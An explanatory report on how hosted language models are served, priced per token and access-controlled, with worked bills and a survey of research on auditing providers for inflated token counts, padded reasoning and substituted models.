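# Prices, rate limits and access restrictions on hosted language models: how they work and whom they favour

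## What a hosted model is and who controls access to it

A hosted model is a language model that runs on a company's servers and that customers use over the internet. Most of the strongest language models are available only in this form. Customers never hold the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers learned in training that determine what text it produces. The company running the servers can therefore charge for each use, limit how much a customer uses per minute, refuse some customers and switch the model off. Governments have at times used this control for their own purposes. A firm that builds a product on a hosted model is subject to these terms.

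Many people know hosted models from chat applications such as ChatGPT. Businesses mostly use them through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model and receive answers. Prices per token, rate limits and most access rules apply to API use.

### What happens to a request

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, shows a nearly minimal request. The customer's program names a model (Claude Opus 5.5), limits the reply to 1,024 tokens, and sends one message, "Hello, Claude". The response contains the text "Hello!", a note that the model ended its turn on its own, and a count of 12 input tokens and 6 output tokens. Anthropic's *API overview* explains that the program must also send a credential with the request, usually an API key, which is a secret string tied to an account. The provider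 therefore knows which account each request comes from before the model processes it.

Before a model processes text, software cuts it into pieces called tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) gives the example "tiktoken is great!", which one of the company's encodings cuts into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". The software's unusual name is split, while the common words stay whole and include the space before them. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token in English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The ratio varies by language and model, so a million tokens from one company may hold more or less text than a million from another.

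By that rule "Hello, Claude" should come to three or four tokens, and Anthropic counted 12. The likely reason is that the count covers more than the visible words: OpenAI's own input counts include formatting tokens that mark who is speaking and where a message begins and ends, and Anthropic's presumably do something similar. Conversations add to the count in another way. The API normally keeps no memory between requests, so the customer's program resends the whole exchange at every turn. When the same example goes on with a six-word question, the input rises to 30 tokens, because the first greeting and the first reply travel again with it. (Anthropic is testing a feature that stores the conversation for a few minutes, so that the program need send only what is new.)

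*Simulate Before You Scale* (Guhathakurta, Toslali and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way a provider handles a request: admission control accepts or rejects it, a router sends it to one of many running copies of the model, and that copy's scheduler sets when it runs. The chips then process the request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, they process the entire prompt in parallel, and the limit is how fast they can do arithmetic. In the second, called decode, they produce the answer one token at a time, feeding each new token back in to get the next, until the model generates a special token that marks the end. Every decode step has to read the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for all the text so far, and here the limit is how fast the chips can move data out of memory. The difference between the phases is a large part of why providers usually charge more for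 output than for input.

A request rarely has the chips to itself, because the provider keeps them busy by grouping requests from many customers into a batch. Each step yields one token for every request at the decode stage. A step takes as long as its slowest request, so one customer's very long prompt can delay other customers' answers. Memory is the harder constraint. The key-value cache grows with the length of the text, and once it fills the available memory, the system drops some running requests and must later recompute or reload their cached work. Guhathakurta and colleagues point out that this can cause still more requests to be dropped, since the recomputation adds to the load. They also describe the default policy of one widely adopted serving platform, which admits every request until the cluster is saturated and then rejects those marked as lower priority. A provider under heavy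 load has to ration access somehow, and under a policy like this someone has to decide which customers' requests get lower priority.

Finally, the provider charges for the call. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), an economic study of the API market, reports that providers mainly meter four kinds of token: the prompt, the answer, the reasoning that some models generate before they answer, and prompt text stored from an earlier call, which can be reused at lower cost. Each kind has a price per million tokens, and the bill is the sum. OpenAI does not show customers the reasoning tokens as answer text but bills them as output, so a short reply can cost more than its length suggests. At three dollars per million input tokens and fifteen per million output tokens, for example, the greeting above would cost a little over a hundredth of a cent. Such small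 charges begin to matter only when software sends requests by the million, as much software now does.

### Creators, providers and aggregators

Three kinds of business supply language models to applications, and some companies are more than one kind. Creators, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the models. Inference providers run them on large clusters of chips and sell access to them. Aggregators run marketplaces that pass customers' requests to many providers.

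The three big cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud) sell access to many firms' models alongside their other computing services. Creators such as OpenAI and Anthropic also sell access directly, probably using chips rented from those same clouds. Specialists such as Together AI, Cerebras and Groq typically serve only models with public weights and compete on speed, reliability and price.

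Contracts determine which clouds may sell which closed models. Demirer and colleagues, whose data end in 2025, found Amazon and Google serving Anthropic's models and Microsoft serving OpenAI's. That division no longer holds for either developer. Anthropic now lists all three clouds as ways to access Claude. In April 2026 Amazon, which had long run one of the world's largest clouds but lacked permission to sell OpenAI's models, began to offer them. Axios reported in *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026) that this came one day after OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms for their partnership, which had required developers to use Azure for most OpenAI services.

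Which company runs a model's servers can depend on the platform. Amazon operates Claude on Bedrock, and Google operates it on one of two Google Cloud offerings. Anthropic operates it inside the partner's cloud on Microsoft Foundry, the other Google offering and a second Amazon service. Features differ by platform, and the company a customer has to contact when something stops working may differ too.

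The leading aggregator is OpenRouter, which gives a developer one account and one request format for hundreds of models. For each request, the choice of model is separate from the choice of which of more than 60 providers runs it, and the customer can set a maximum price or name a fallback model. Demirer and colleagues report that OpenRouter charged 5.5 percent on purchased credits, or 5 percent of the equivalent price when customers brought their own key from a creator such as OpenAI. An aggregator makes it much easier to change models, but it cannot offer a closed model that the creator has declined to supply.

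### Closed and open-weight models

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access to a model: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. The step from API access to download matters most for control, because the creator then releases the weights to others.

The creator of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers or those of contracted partners. No other company can run the model more cheaply, serve customers the creator refuses, or keep offering it after the creator stops. A customer who dislikes the terms can switch to another model, but it will behave differently and may be weaker.

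With an open-weight model all of that becomes possible, given the hardware. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that take up 1.56 terabytes. The chipmaker AMD (2026) tested a set-up with eight of its accelerators, each with 288 gibibytes of memory, and calculated that the weights plus one very long conversation would fill about 205 gibibytes on each. Only a small fraction of the model is active for any given token, but the active part keeps changing, so the whole model has to stay loaded. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of the eight Nvidia chips recommended for DeepSeek v3, an earlier and smaller open-weight model, at about $256,000, excluding servers. Any organisation can therefore run models of this size if it can buy or rent hardware on that scale, and many smaller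 open models will run on far less.

Open weights can also come with conditions. The licence for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* lets people use, modify and resell the model for free, but a company that sells access to language models and takes in more than $20 million a year, counting its affiliates, needs a separate agreement before it may use Kimi K3 commercially. Purely internal use is exempt. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. DeepSeek V4 Flash has the more permissive MIT licence, and NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* page offers a trial of the model on the servers of a company that had no part in making it.

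Most users of open-weight models probably never download anything. They send requests to a provider, so for them Kimi K3 is a hosted model with a price and a rate limit, just as a closed model is. But they can switch providers and keep using the same model. On the day Moonshot released the weights, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers offering it through OpenRouter. Most of them charged the same as Moonshot, so a choice of sellers does not immediately lower the price. For the first eleven days after its launch, Kimi K3 had been available only on Moonshot's platform, and customers depended on Moonshot as much as customers of any closed model depend on its creator.

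A creator that publishes a model gives up the ability to intervene later. As Solaiman and colleagues note, a provider can monitor what passes through an API, slow it down, and block a user at any time. It can do none of this with a copy that runs on somebody else's machines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of released weights as spreading irreversibly, with safeguards that are relatively easy to remove. For these reasons, advocates of structured access want developers to offer dangerous abilities only through a supervised interface. Customers may still prefer a downloaded copy, because it stays the same for as long as they keep it running, while a hosted model can change without notice or slow down when demand is high.

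### The four controls

A provider controls the servers, so it can govern how a model is used, mainly by setting the price, limiting how much people can use, deciding who is eligible, and deciding how long the model stays available. A model's creator can do the same through a provider.

A price can recover costs and make bulk abuse expensive, but a rich customer with bad intentions can pay it as easily as one with good intentions. A quantity limit, normally a rate limit on requests or tokens per minute, can keep one customer from crowding out the rest and can slow large-scale misuse, but it doesn't stop a single harmful request that fits under the cap.

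Eligibility rules decide who may use a model or some of its abilities, and they can be quite fine-grained. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the technical description of its main API, describes three levels of access to cybersecurity abilities that a request can specify. Amazon sells OpenAI's specialised cybersecurity models only to eligible customers. Such rules can keep a person out completely, but they are only as reliable as the checks used to enforce them. Solaiman and colleagues observe that verification methods vary in reliability and that terms of use are hard to enforce.

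Whoever controls a model's continued availability can retire or withdraw it. OpenAI has announced that several older models, including GPT-5.1 and a small version of GPT-5.4 dated March 2026, will shut down on 1 April 2027. Retiring a closed model can end all use of it, including by people who have built a business on it. Retirement cannot recall weights already published or undo what customers have done with the model's answers.

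Each of these controls can serve several purposes at once, so it is hard for outsiders to establish the motive behind any one of them. Anthropic states that its rate and spend limits exist "to prevent misuse and manage capacity". Both reasons are plausible, because a cap slows abusers and chip memory restricts how many requests can run together. The same cap also slows a competitor that wants to collect millions of answers to train a rival model, a practice known as distillation. High prices deter some malicious users but also exclude people who cannot afford them. A regional block may prevent misuse from a country while depriving that country's firms of a tool their foreign competitors have. Retiring an old model frees chips, removes a system whose safeguards may be out of date, and pushes customers towards the successor.

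A creator may well have all of these reasons at once, and its staff might disagree about which came first. The form of a control gives some evidence of the reasons behind it. If a limit existed only to protect capacity, there would be little reason to apply it when chips are idle. A limit that existed only to prevent misuse should not rise just because a customer has spent more money, although a provider could reply that a long record of paid bills is a sign of good faith.

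## How a per-token bill is calculated

Of the four controls, price is the most visible, because providers publish it as a list of rates per million tokens. For a single request the bill is:

bill = (F × f + W × w + R × r + O × o) ÷ 1,000,000

The capital letters are token counts. F is fresh input, W is input that the provider processes and stores for later (a cache write), R is input that it reuses from an earlier request (a cache read), and O is output. The lowercase letters are the matching rates in dollars per million tokens. Every input token falls under exactly one of F, W and R. Output includes the model's reasoning, which Google and OpenAI bill at the output rate.

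Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 for fresh input, $5 for a cache write that lasts five minutes, $0.20 for a cache read and $20 for output, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Output therefore costs five times as much as fresh input and a hundred times as much as a cache read. GPT-6.2 Astra costs twice as much as Opus in every category, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models*. Gemini 4 Neon costs a quarter less than Opus for input, cache reads and output, according to Google Cloud, so these ratios are the same at all three companies.

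### Why output costs more and cached text less

Arithmetic speed limits how fast a chip can read a prompt, while memory bandwidth limits how fast it can write an answer. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains the difference with the roofline model, in which the achievable speed is the smaller of P and B × I. P is the chip's peak rate of arithmetic, B is its memory bandwidth, and I is the number of operations it performs for each byte it fetches from memory.

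A model can process thousands of prompt tokens with one fetch of its weights from memory, so the arithmetic intensity I is high. Generating an answer takes a new fetch for each token, which makes I low. Batching raises it because many requests share each fetch. But each request has its own key-value cache, so the work of reading the caches stays limited by memory bandwidth however large the batch.

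*Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that chips use half or more of their arithmetic capacity while reading a prompt, and concludes that input should cost about a third as much as output. At current list prices, it costs a fifth as much. The estimate assumes a context short enough that fetching the key-value cache adds little cost, which is often untrue for agents. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a real cost, but some may equally be margin.

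The cost of a long context can be roughly estimated. The same paper values an hour of Nvidia's H100 chip at $2, with a bandwidth of 3.3 terabytes per second, and puts the cache of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 at about 60 kilobytes per token. With 50,000 tokens of context, the chip must fetch 3 gigabytes of cache for every token it generates, which adds about 50 cents per million output tokens. With 500,000 tokens, it adds about $5.

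Cached input costs less because the provider has already processed it. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) explains that a server can keep the key-value cache from one request and reuse it for a later request that starts with the same text. The match must be unbroken from the first token because each token's cache entry depends on everything before it. A program that puts the current time in the first line of its prompt therefore loses the discount on nearly all of the rest.

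Storing a cache still costs the provider money, because the cache either takes up memory on the chip or has to be moved back from slower memory. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input rate to store text for five minutes and twice the input rate for an hour. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the input rate for 30 minutes and 2.5 times for 12 hours. Google instead charges for storage by the hour on its developer platform. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, it charges 50 cents per million tokens per hour until the end of 2026, on top of the price of each read.

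### A worked bill

Suppose a coding agent, a program in which a model repeatedly reads files, edits code and runs tests, makes 30 calls to Claude Opus 5.5. Each call starts with the same 50,000 tokens of instructions and code, adds 2,000 tokens of new input and produces 1,500 tokens of output, 1,000 of which are reasoning. Doubling the reasoning raises the output to 2,500 tokens per call.

| | No caching | Caching | Caching, twice the reasoning |
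|---|---|---|---|
| Shared text, first call (50,000 tokens) | $0.20 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Shared text, 29 later calls (1,450,000 tokens) | $5.80 | $0.29 | $0.29 |
| New input (60,000 tokens) | $0.24 | $0.24 | $0.24 |
| Output (45,000 tokens, or 75,000 in the last column) | $0.90 | $0.90 | $1.50 |
| **Total** | **$7.14** | **$1.68** | **$2.28** |

Caching cuts the bill by 76 percent, so changes in the amount of reasoning have a much larger proportional effect. Doubling the reasoning adds 60 cents with or without caching, which raises the uncached bill by 8 percent and the cached bill by 36 percent. In the middle column, output is less than 3 percent of the tokens but 54 percent of the cost.

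Real agents show a similar split. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured a coding agent at Kimi K3's list prices. At low reasoning effort, cached input made up 90 percent of the tokens and 27 percent of the cost, while output made up 3.6 percent of the tokens and 54 percent of the cost. By contrast, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models on 500 real software problems and found that input cost more than output, even with caching. The price of cache reads can determine which is larger. A cache read costs a twentieth of the input rate on Opus 5.5 and a tenth on most other Claude models. At a tenth, the reads in the table would cost 58 cents, and input would be more than half of the bill.

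The example costs less than most real sessions because its prompts never grow. The agents that Bai and colleagues studied sent their whole history again with every call. If the 30 calls in the example did the same, the last prompt would hold 153,500 tokens. The session would cost $13.23 without caching and about $2.25 with it, if each call cached its new text for the next.

If a test run or a lunch break lasts longer than the five minutes, the next call has to store the shared text again, which costs 25 cents instead of the 1 cent it would cost to read it. Storing the text for an hour at the start costs 15 cents more than storing it for five minutes, so the longer option saves money if it prevents even one such lapse.

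Some charges fall outside the formula. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $10 per thousand web searches, plus the tokens in the results. Anthropic lets a model fetch a web page at no extra charge, but the page counts as input. The company estimates that a 500-kilobyte research paper is about 125,000 tokens, so reading it once costs 50 cents at Opus 5.5's rate.

### Discounts for waiting, surcharges for speed and place

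A provider can run non-urgent work whenever it has spare chips. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all take 50 percent off for batch processing, in which the customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later. OpenAI also offers smaller discounts for shorter waits on at least some models, with 30 percent off if it can take up to two hours to answer a request and 40 percent off if it can take up to eight. An agent can seldom use the batch discount within a session, because each call depends on the answer to the one before.

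Providers charge more for faster responses. Anthropic's fast mode doubles the price of Opus 5.5 for up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second. OpenAI's fast mode also doubles the price, and a faster option for GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast, costs three times the standard rate, rising to six times in March 2027. Google's priority service for Gemini 3.8 Flash costs 1.8 times the standard price. Faster responses probably cost more because the provider runs fewer requests together, so fewer customers share the cost of each fetch of the model's weights.

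Restricting where a request is processed typically adds about 10 percent to the price. Anthropic multiplies every token price by 1.1 for customers who require processing in the United States. OpenAI adds 10 percent for regional processing on models released since 5 March 2026, and Google Cloud adds 10 percent for its newer Gemini models when a customer chooses a specific region instead of the global service. A provider that must keep a request in one country can't send it to idle chips in another, which probably explains part of the surcharge. Anthropic multiplies its surcharges together, so the $1.68 session would cost $3.70 with fast mode and US-only processing.

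A long prompt can move a whole request into a higher price band. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, when a prompt exceeds 272,000 input tokens, the full request is charged at twice the normal rate for input and 1.5 times the normal rate for output. A request with 272,000 fresh tokens and a 1,500-token answer costs $2.80. With another thousand input tokens, it costs $5.57. Anthropic has no such threshold for most of its recent models, but its cheapest, Claude Haiku 5.5, becomes five times as expensive once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, including cached tokens. The growing session described above would pass that threshold on its fifteenth call, and the higher rate would apply to every call after it.

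### What happened to bills when prices and tokenizers changed

Providers calculate a bill by multiplying token counts by per-token rates, but they publish only the rates in advance. A new model can change the counts as well as the rates, by writing answers of a different length or by splitting the same text into more tokens. The aggregator OpenRouter can see the combined effect in the bills of customers who switch models.

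GPT-5.5 launched in April 2026 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, double the price of GPT-5.4. OpenAI said that the new model would give shorter answers. To measure how far this offset the higher price, *GPT-5.5 Price Increase* (Summerville, 2026), an OpenRouter study from that May, compared requests from users who switched from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 as their main model. It used their requests from 21–23 April, before the launch, and 25–28 April, after it. For each range of prompt lengths, it divided the average amount billed by OpenRouter's own token count, which is calculated the same way for every model. The cost of a given amount of text rose by 49 to 92 percent, depending on prompt length.

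In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville had already applied this method to a case where the listed price did not change. Claude Opus 4.7 cost the same as Opus 4.6, $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, but it used a new tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. Anthropic had warned that the same input could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens. Across more than a million requests, OpenRouter found that token counts rose by 32 to 45 percent relative to its own count, which treats every four ordinary characters as one token. Costs rose by 12 to 27 percent for all but the shortest prompts.

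| Prompt length (tokens) | GPT-5.5: median answer length | GPT-5.5: cost | Opus 4.7: median answer length | Opus 4.7: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | +7% | +92% | −62% | −2% |
| 2,000–10,000 | +52% | +69% | +4% | +27% |
| 10,000–25,000 | −32% | +51% | +30% | +25% |
| 25,000–50,000 | −19% | +62% | +13% | +21% |
| 50,000–128,000 | −28% | +49% | +19% | +12% |
| Over 128,000 | −34% | +85% | +26% | +15% |

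Caching explains much of why Opus 4.7's costs rose less than its token counts. In prompts of over 128,000 tokens, 93 percent of the extra tokens were cache reads, which at the time cost a tenth of the normal rate. The token ratios come from different requests before and after the switch, so they don't isolate the tokenizer's effect perfectly. Summerville compares them with a direct count in Willison's *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (2026), which found about 1.46 times as many tokens in a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). Anthropic now lists the typical increase as about 30 percent on its price page.

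The GPT-5.5 figures are harder to explain. Summerville credits shorter answers with softening the increase, and that fits for most long prompts. But for prompts of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, the median answer grew by half and the cost rose by only 69 percent. Since every rate doubled and answers got longer, the cost should have at least doubled. Something else must have changed, perhaps the share of input that came from the cache, or the average answer length may have moved differently from the median. The later window also included a weekend, unlike the earlier one, and people who switch to a new model within days of its release may not be typical customers.

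Both studies also measure cost per unit of text, so their results don't reflect changes in the number of calls needed to finish a job. If GPT-5.5 finished a job in half as many calls as GPT-5.4, these customers might have paid no more than before.

### Cost per completed task

Models vary greatly in how many tokens they use to complete the same task, so a model with a lower listed price can cost more to run. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on nine sets of test questions and found that the model with the lower listed price cost more in 55 of 252 pairwise comparisons, or 22 percent. In an updated version of the paper, this happened in about a third of 336 comparisons. Gemini 3 Flash's listed price was 78 percent below GPT-5.2's, but it cost 22 percent more across all the tasks.

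Reasoning was the main cause. On one competition problem that both models solved, GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. When Chen and colleagues recomputed the bills without charging for reasoning, 70 percent of the reversals disappeared. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) finds that reasoning accounts for 94.7 percent of the cost in the median run with reasoning on. That share is far higher than in the coding session above, presumably because test questions have short prompts and short answers. Tokenizers can also cause reversals. *Switchcraft* (2026) studies software that picks a model for each request. In that study, Qwen-3.5-9B had a lower listed price than GPT-5-nano but cost 29 percent more per request, because it split the same text into about twice as many tokens and wrote longer answers.

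Newer models show the same pattern. Willison (2026) reproduces figures from Artificial Analysis, which tests models and publishes the cost of running each one through its benchmark. At their highest effort settings, GPT-6 Astra cost $5,324 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost $7,260, although Astra's input and output rates are five times Sonnet's. Among small models, Muse Ember and Claude Haiku 5.5 are priced the same for short prompts. They reach similar scores at high effort, but Ember costs about 14 cents per task and Haiku about 25 cents.

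A cheap attempt can still be poor value if it fails. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability s, and the customer can recognise a failure and try again, the expected cost of a success is c ÷ s. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) measured this cost on 30 problems from a mathematics competition. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 at an average of 2.3 cents per attempt, or 2.5 cents per correct answer. Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 at 21.6 cents each.

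Terra is the obvious choice for exercises like these. But a customer who can't tell a wrong answer from a right one also has to consider the damage done by wrong answers. On Moon's numbers, Fable costs 19 cents more per attempt and avoids about one wrong answer in every 15 attempts, so it is worth the extra money when a mistake costs more than roughly $2.90. Thirty problems are too few to make that figure reliable, but it suggests how a model that costs nine times as much per attempt could be the economical one for legal or medical work.

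Costs also vary between attempts with the same model. Moon sent each problem to Claude Sonnet 5 five times with high effort requested and five times with no effort setting, which also means high effort according to Anthropic's documentation. Requests with the explicit setting cost 8.0 cents on average, and those without it cost 7.0. The medians were almost equal, so a few very expensive calls accounted for most of the difference. The spread is wider for agents. In the study by Bai and colleagues, the most expensive of four runs at the same problem typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. The expensive runs were not reliably better. Their agents often opened and edited the same files repeatedly, and most models used more tokens on problems that none of them solved than on problems that all of them solved.

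The customer usually pays for those failures. Since November 2026, Google Cloud has charged for Gemini 4 answers longer than 32,000 tokens even if the request times out. Customers also can't get a reliable estimate of the cost from the model beforehand. Bai and colleagues asked agents to predict their own token use, and the predictions were consistently too low and correlated only weakly or moderately with actual use (0.39 at best).

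## Whether customers can check what they are billed for

Customers can check only part of their bill. The rates are public, but the provider counts the tokens. Economists call this moral hazard, where one side of a deal can raise its own income through actions the other side can't see.

Reasoning charges are the hardest for customers to check. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, note that OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 models return only a summary of the reasoning that the customer pays for. According to *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025), hidden reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one, so most of the output charge can depend on a token count that only the seller can verify. Providers do have honest reasons to withhold the full text, which would make distillation easier and could help attackers get around safeguards.

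Researchers have studied three ways a bill can be misleading: the token count may not match the text, the provider may have padded the text or the reasoning, or the provider may have used a cheaper model than the one it billed for.

### The same text at different prices

A model can write the same word with different tokens. In *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B to translate a sentence about a Brazilian river into German. Two of its answers had identical text, but one took 26 tokens and the other 28, a 7.7 percent difference in price.

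To see how common this is, they gave models 100 prompts per language for each of three tasks (translation, spell-checking and rephrasing), sent each prompt 100 times, and compared the token counts of identical answers. In German, GPT, Claude, Llama and Qwen models all produced mismatched counts in at least one task, with gaps of up to 15 percent, while Gemini produced none. The problem was more common in less widely used languages. In Turkish and Swahili, at least 7 percent of prompts led a GPT-5 model to give identical answers at different prices. The differences don't necessarily cancel out in a long text, because a model that has once split a word unusually tends to split it the same way again.

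The GPT, Claude and Gemini tests ran on the companies' own APIs, so this happens to paying customers. It can happen even when the provider is honest and correctly reports what the model did.

A dishonest provider could exploit the same ambiguity. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025), Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues describe a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens and a provider that reports four. The customer sees the same word either way. Competition could strengthen the temptation, because a seller that halves its advertised price and doubles its reported token counts earns as much per answer as an honest rival while looking cheaper.

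Requiring providers to publish the probability of each token would help somewhat, because many false splits would look implausible. The same paper proves that finding the longest plausible split is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. But a provider can overcharge without finding the longest one. Using a simple shortcut, a simulated provider serving Llama-3.2-1B overcharged by up to 11.2 percent when sampling allowed a wide range of tokens, and by 0.28 percent when it was limited to more likely ones. Both figures are for a fairly high randomness setting, of the kind people use for creative writing.

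### A token-count audit, step by step

In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez propose a test for this kind of over-reporting. A trusted auditor sends the provider one prompt after another and does the following each time:

1. The auditor records the text of the answer and the number of tokens the provider reports.
2. Using the model's own token probabilities, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would need on average to write exactly that text. This involves generating the text several times while blocking any token that would depart from it, then correcting for the effect of the blocking.
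3. The auditor subtracts the estimate from the reported count. Call the difference E.
4. The auditor updates a running score M, which starts at 1, by multiplying it by (1 + λE), where λ is a small positive number.
5. If M rises above 1/α, the auditor flags the provider. With α set to 0.05, the threshold is 20.

For an honest provider, E averages zero, so M behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Someone who starts a fair game with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching $20. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5 percent, however long the audit runs.

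M tends to compound when a provider is dishonest. With the λ of 0.07 that the researchers used for Llama-3.2-1B, three extra tokens in every answer would multiply M by 1.21 each time and push it past 20 after 16 answers. One extra token per answer would take 45 answers. Actual counts vary from answer to answer, and in the experiments the audit needed up to about 70 answers. It raised no false alarms in 150 audits of each honest provider.

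All these providers were simulated using small open-weight models. An auditor can compute the probabilities for any open-weight model without the provider's help, but the provider of a closed model would have to grant access, probably because a regulator required it. The auditor also has to see all the text being checked, so the audit can't cover hidden reasoning.

Hoque and colleagues found a way to evade the test even when the text is visible. The test accumulates evidence over many requests, so small under-reports on most of them can hide large over-reports on a few. In their simulation, a provider raised the total count by 50.85 percent without crossing the threshold. They also found that the estimates in step 2 ran high on reasoning text, so an honest provider's score drifted downwards, which gave a dishonest provider some extra room to over-report. An auditor could keep the threshold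 secret to stop a provider from rehearsing the audit, but over-reports and under-reports could still offset each other.

### Hidden reasoning

CoIn (Sun, Wang et al., 2025) tries to check reasoning without revealing it. The provider converts each reasoning token into a numerical fingerprint and combines the fingerprints into a hash tree, whose top value would change if anyone altered an entry. The provider gives that value to an auditor, who then requests a small sample of fingerprints and checks that they belong to the tree, which commits the provider to a particular token count.

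The provider could still have filled the tree with junk tokens, so two small neural networks score how well the sampled tokens fit the surrounding reasoning and how relevant that reasoning is to the answer. On reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, CoIn detected up to 94.7 percent of padded cases when there was three times as much padding as genuine reasoning. When 10 percent of the tokens were fake, it detected 40.1 percent. CoIn also wrongly flags some honest providers, partly because genuine reasoning includes passages that contribute nothing to the answer. To clear itself, an honest provider that is flagged has to disclose the original text, which it wanted to keep hidden.

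PALACE, from *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), needs less from the provider during the audit. It predicts how much reasoning a question and answer should have taken, and flags bills that are far from the prediction. But it learns from examples that the provider supplies.

Hoque and colleagues attacked both systems and argue that they share a basic weakness because they rely on evidence from the company being audited. CoIn can establish that a provider submitted relevant-looking text of a certain length, but not that the model wrote it while answering the question. In their tests, a provider could inflate hidden reasoning by an average of 1,469 percent under CoIn, enough to turn an honest $100 bill into one for about $1,569. Under PALACE, with manipulated training examples, the figure was 247 percent. When the auditor chose CoIn's scoring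 network only after the provider had committed to its text, the share of fabricated passages that got through fell from 73 percent to at most 28 percent.

These are laboratory results on public data. None of the three papers reports a company padding its hidden reasoning. That is weak evidence that companies are honest, because outsiders would struggle to detect padding.

### Answers made longer on purpose

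A provider can also count tokens accurately but make the model write longer answers, for example by adding an instruction that the customer never sees. In September 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the Chen and colleagues who studied price reversals) tested five ways to do this on four open-weight models in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*. Every method made answers at least 10 times longer on every model, while accuracy fell by only 1.88 percentage points on average. The largest increase was 720-fold, but the questions were multiple-choice and normally got very short answers. Responses were capped at 4,096 tokens, so the normal answers in that case must have averaged fewer than six tokens. Increases this large seem unlikely for work that already needs long answers.

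The team's audit relies on their observation that once one method had lengthened the answers, a second added much less. The customer sends 20 questions twice, once as they are and once with a request to set out the reasoning step by step. Normally the request makes an answer much longer. A question scores one point if the answer grows by 60 percent or less, and two if it doesn't grow at all. If the three highest scores add up to 3 or more, the audit flags the service. The audit takes 40 calls and needs no cooperation from the provider.

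The audit raised an alarm 85.1 percent of the time, averaged over the models, the methods and every share of manipulated requests from none to all. False alarms averaged less than 2 percent, but reached 7.3 percent for Qwen3-32B when the provider had added only the harmless sentence "You are a helpful assistant."

Chen and colleagues then tried the audit on 15 third-party services selling access to GPT models, and it flagged seven. They don't claim that any of the seven is cheating. All seven advertised newer models from the GPT-5 series, and six of them scored exactly 3, while all four services advertising GPT-4o mini scored zero. The audit may have flagged the seven only because the newer models respond less to the extra request. The team had calibrated the test on open-weight models, and running it on OpenAI's own API would help to show whether this is the explanation.

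### A cheaper model in place of the one ordered

A provider can save money by replacing the model a customer pays for with a smaller or older one, or with a compressed version of the same model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) compares several ways to detect this, such as asking the model to identify itself and checking its benchmark scores and token probabilities.

*API-TAIL* (2026) explains why substitution is hard to detect. A provider may use the cheaper model for only a small share of requests, which saves money and leaves most answers unchanged. Honest providers also run the same model with different randomness settings, hidden instructions and software, so an unusual answer doesn't prove a swap. The paper's proposed test needs only answers from the provider, but the auditor must also have the advertised model's weights. A customer of a closed model can at best compare a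 reseller's answers with those from the creator's own API.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, made that comparison for "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without saying how they obtain it. They found 17 such services in use in 187 academic papers, and tested eight models at each of three popular ones. Of the 24 combinations, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which sends chosen prompts and compares the answers with those of known models. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 percent of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's API and about 37 percent through the shadow APIs. A fingerprint match is probabilistic and doesn't prove which model was running or why, but a drop in accuracy that large matters to a researcher or a patient whatever its cause.

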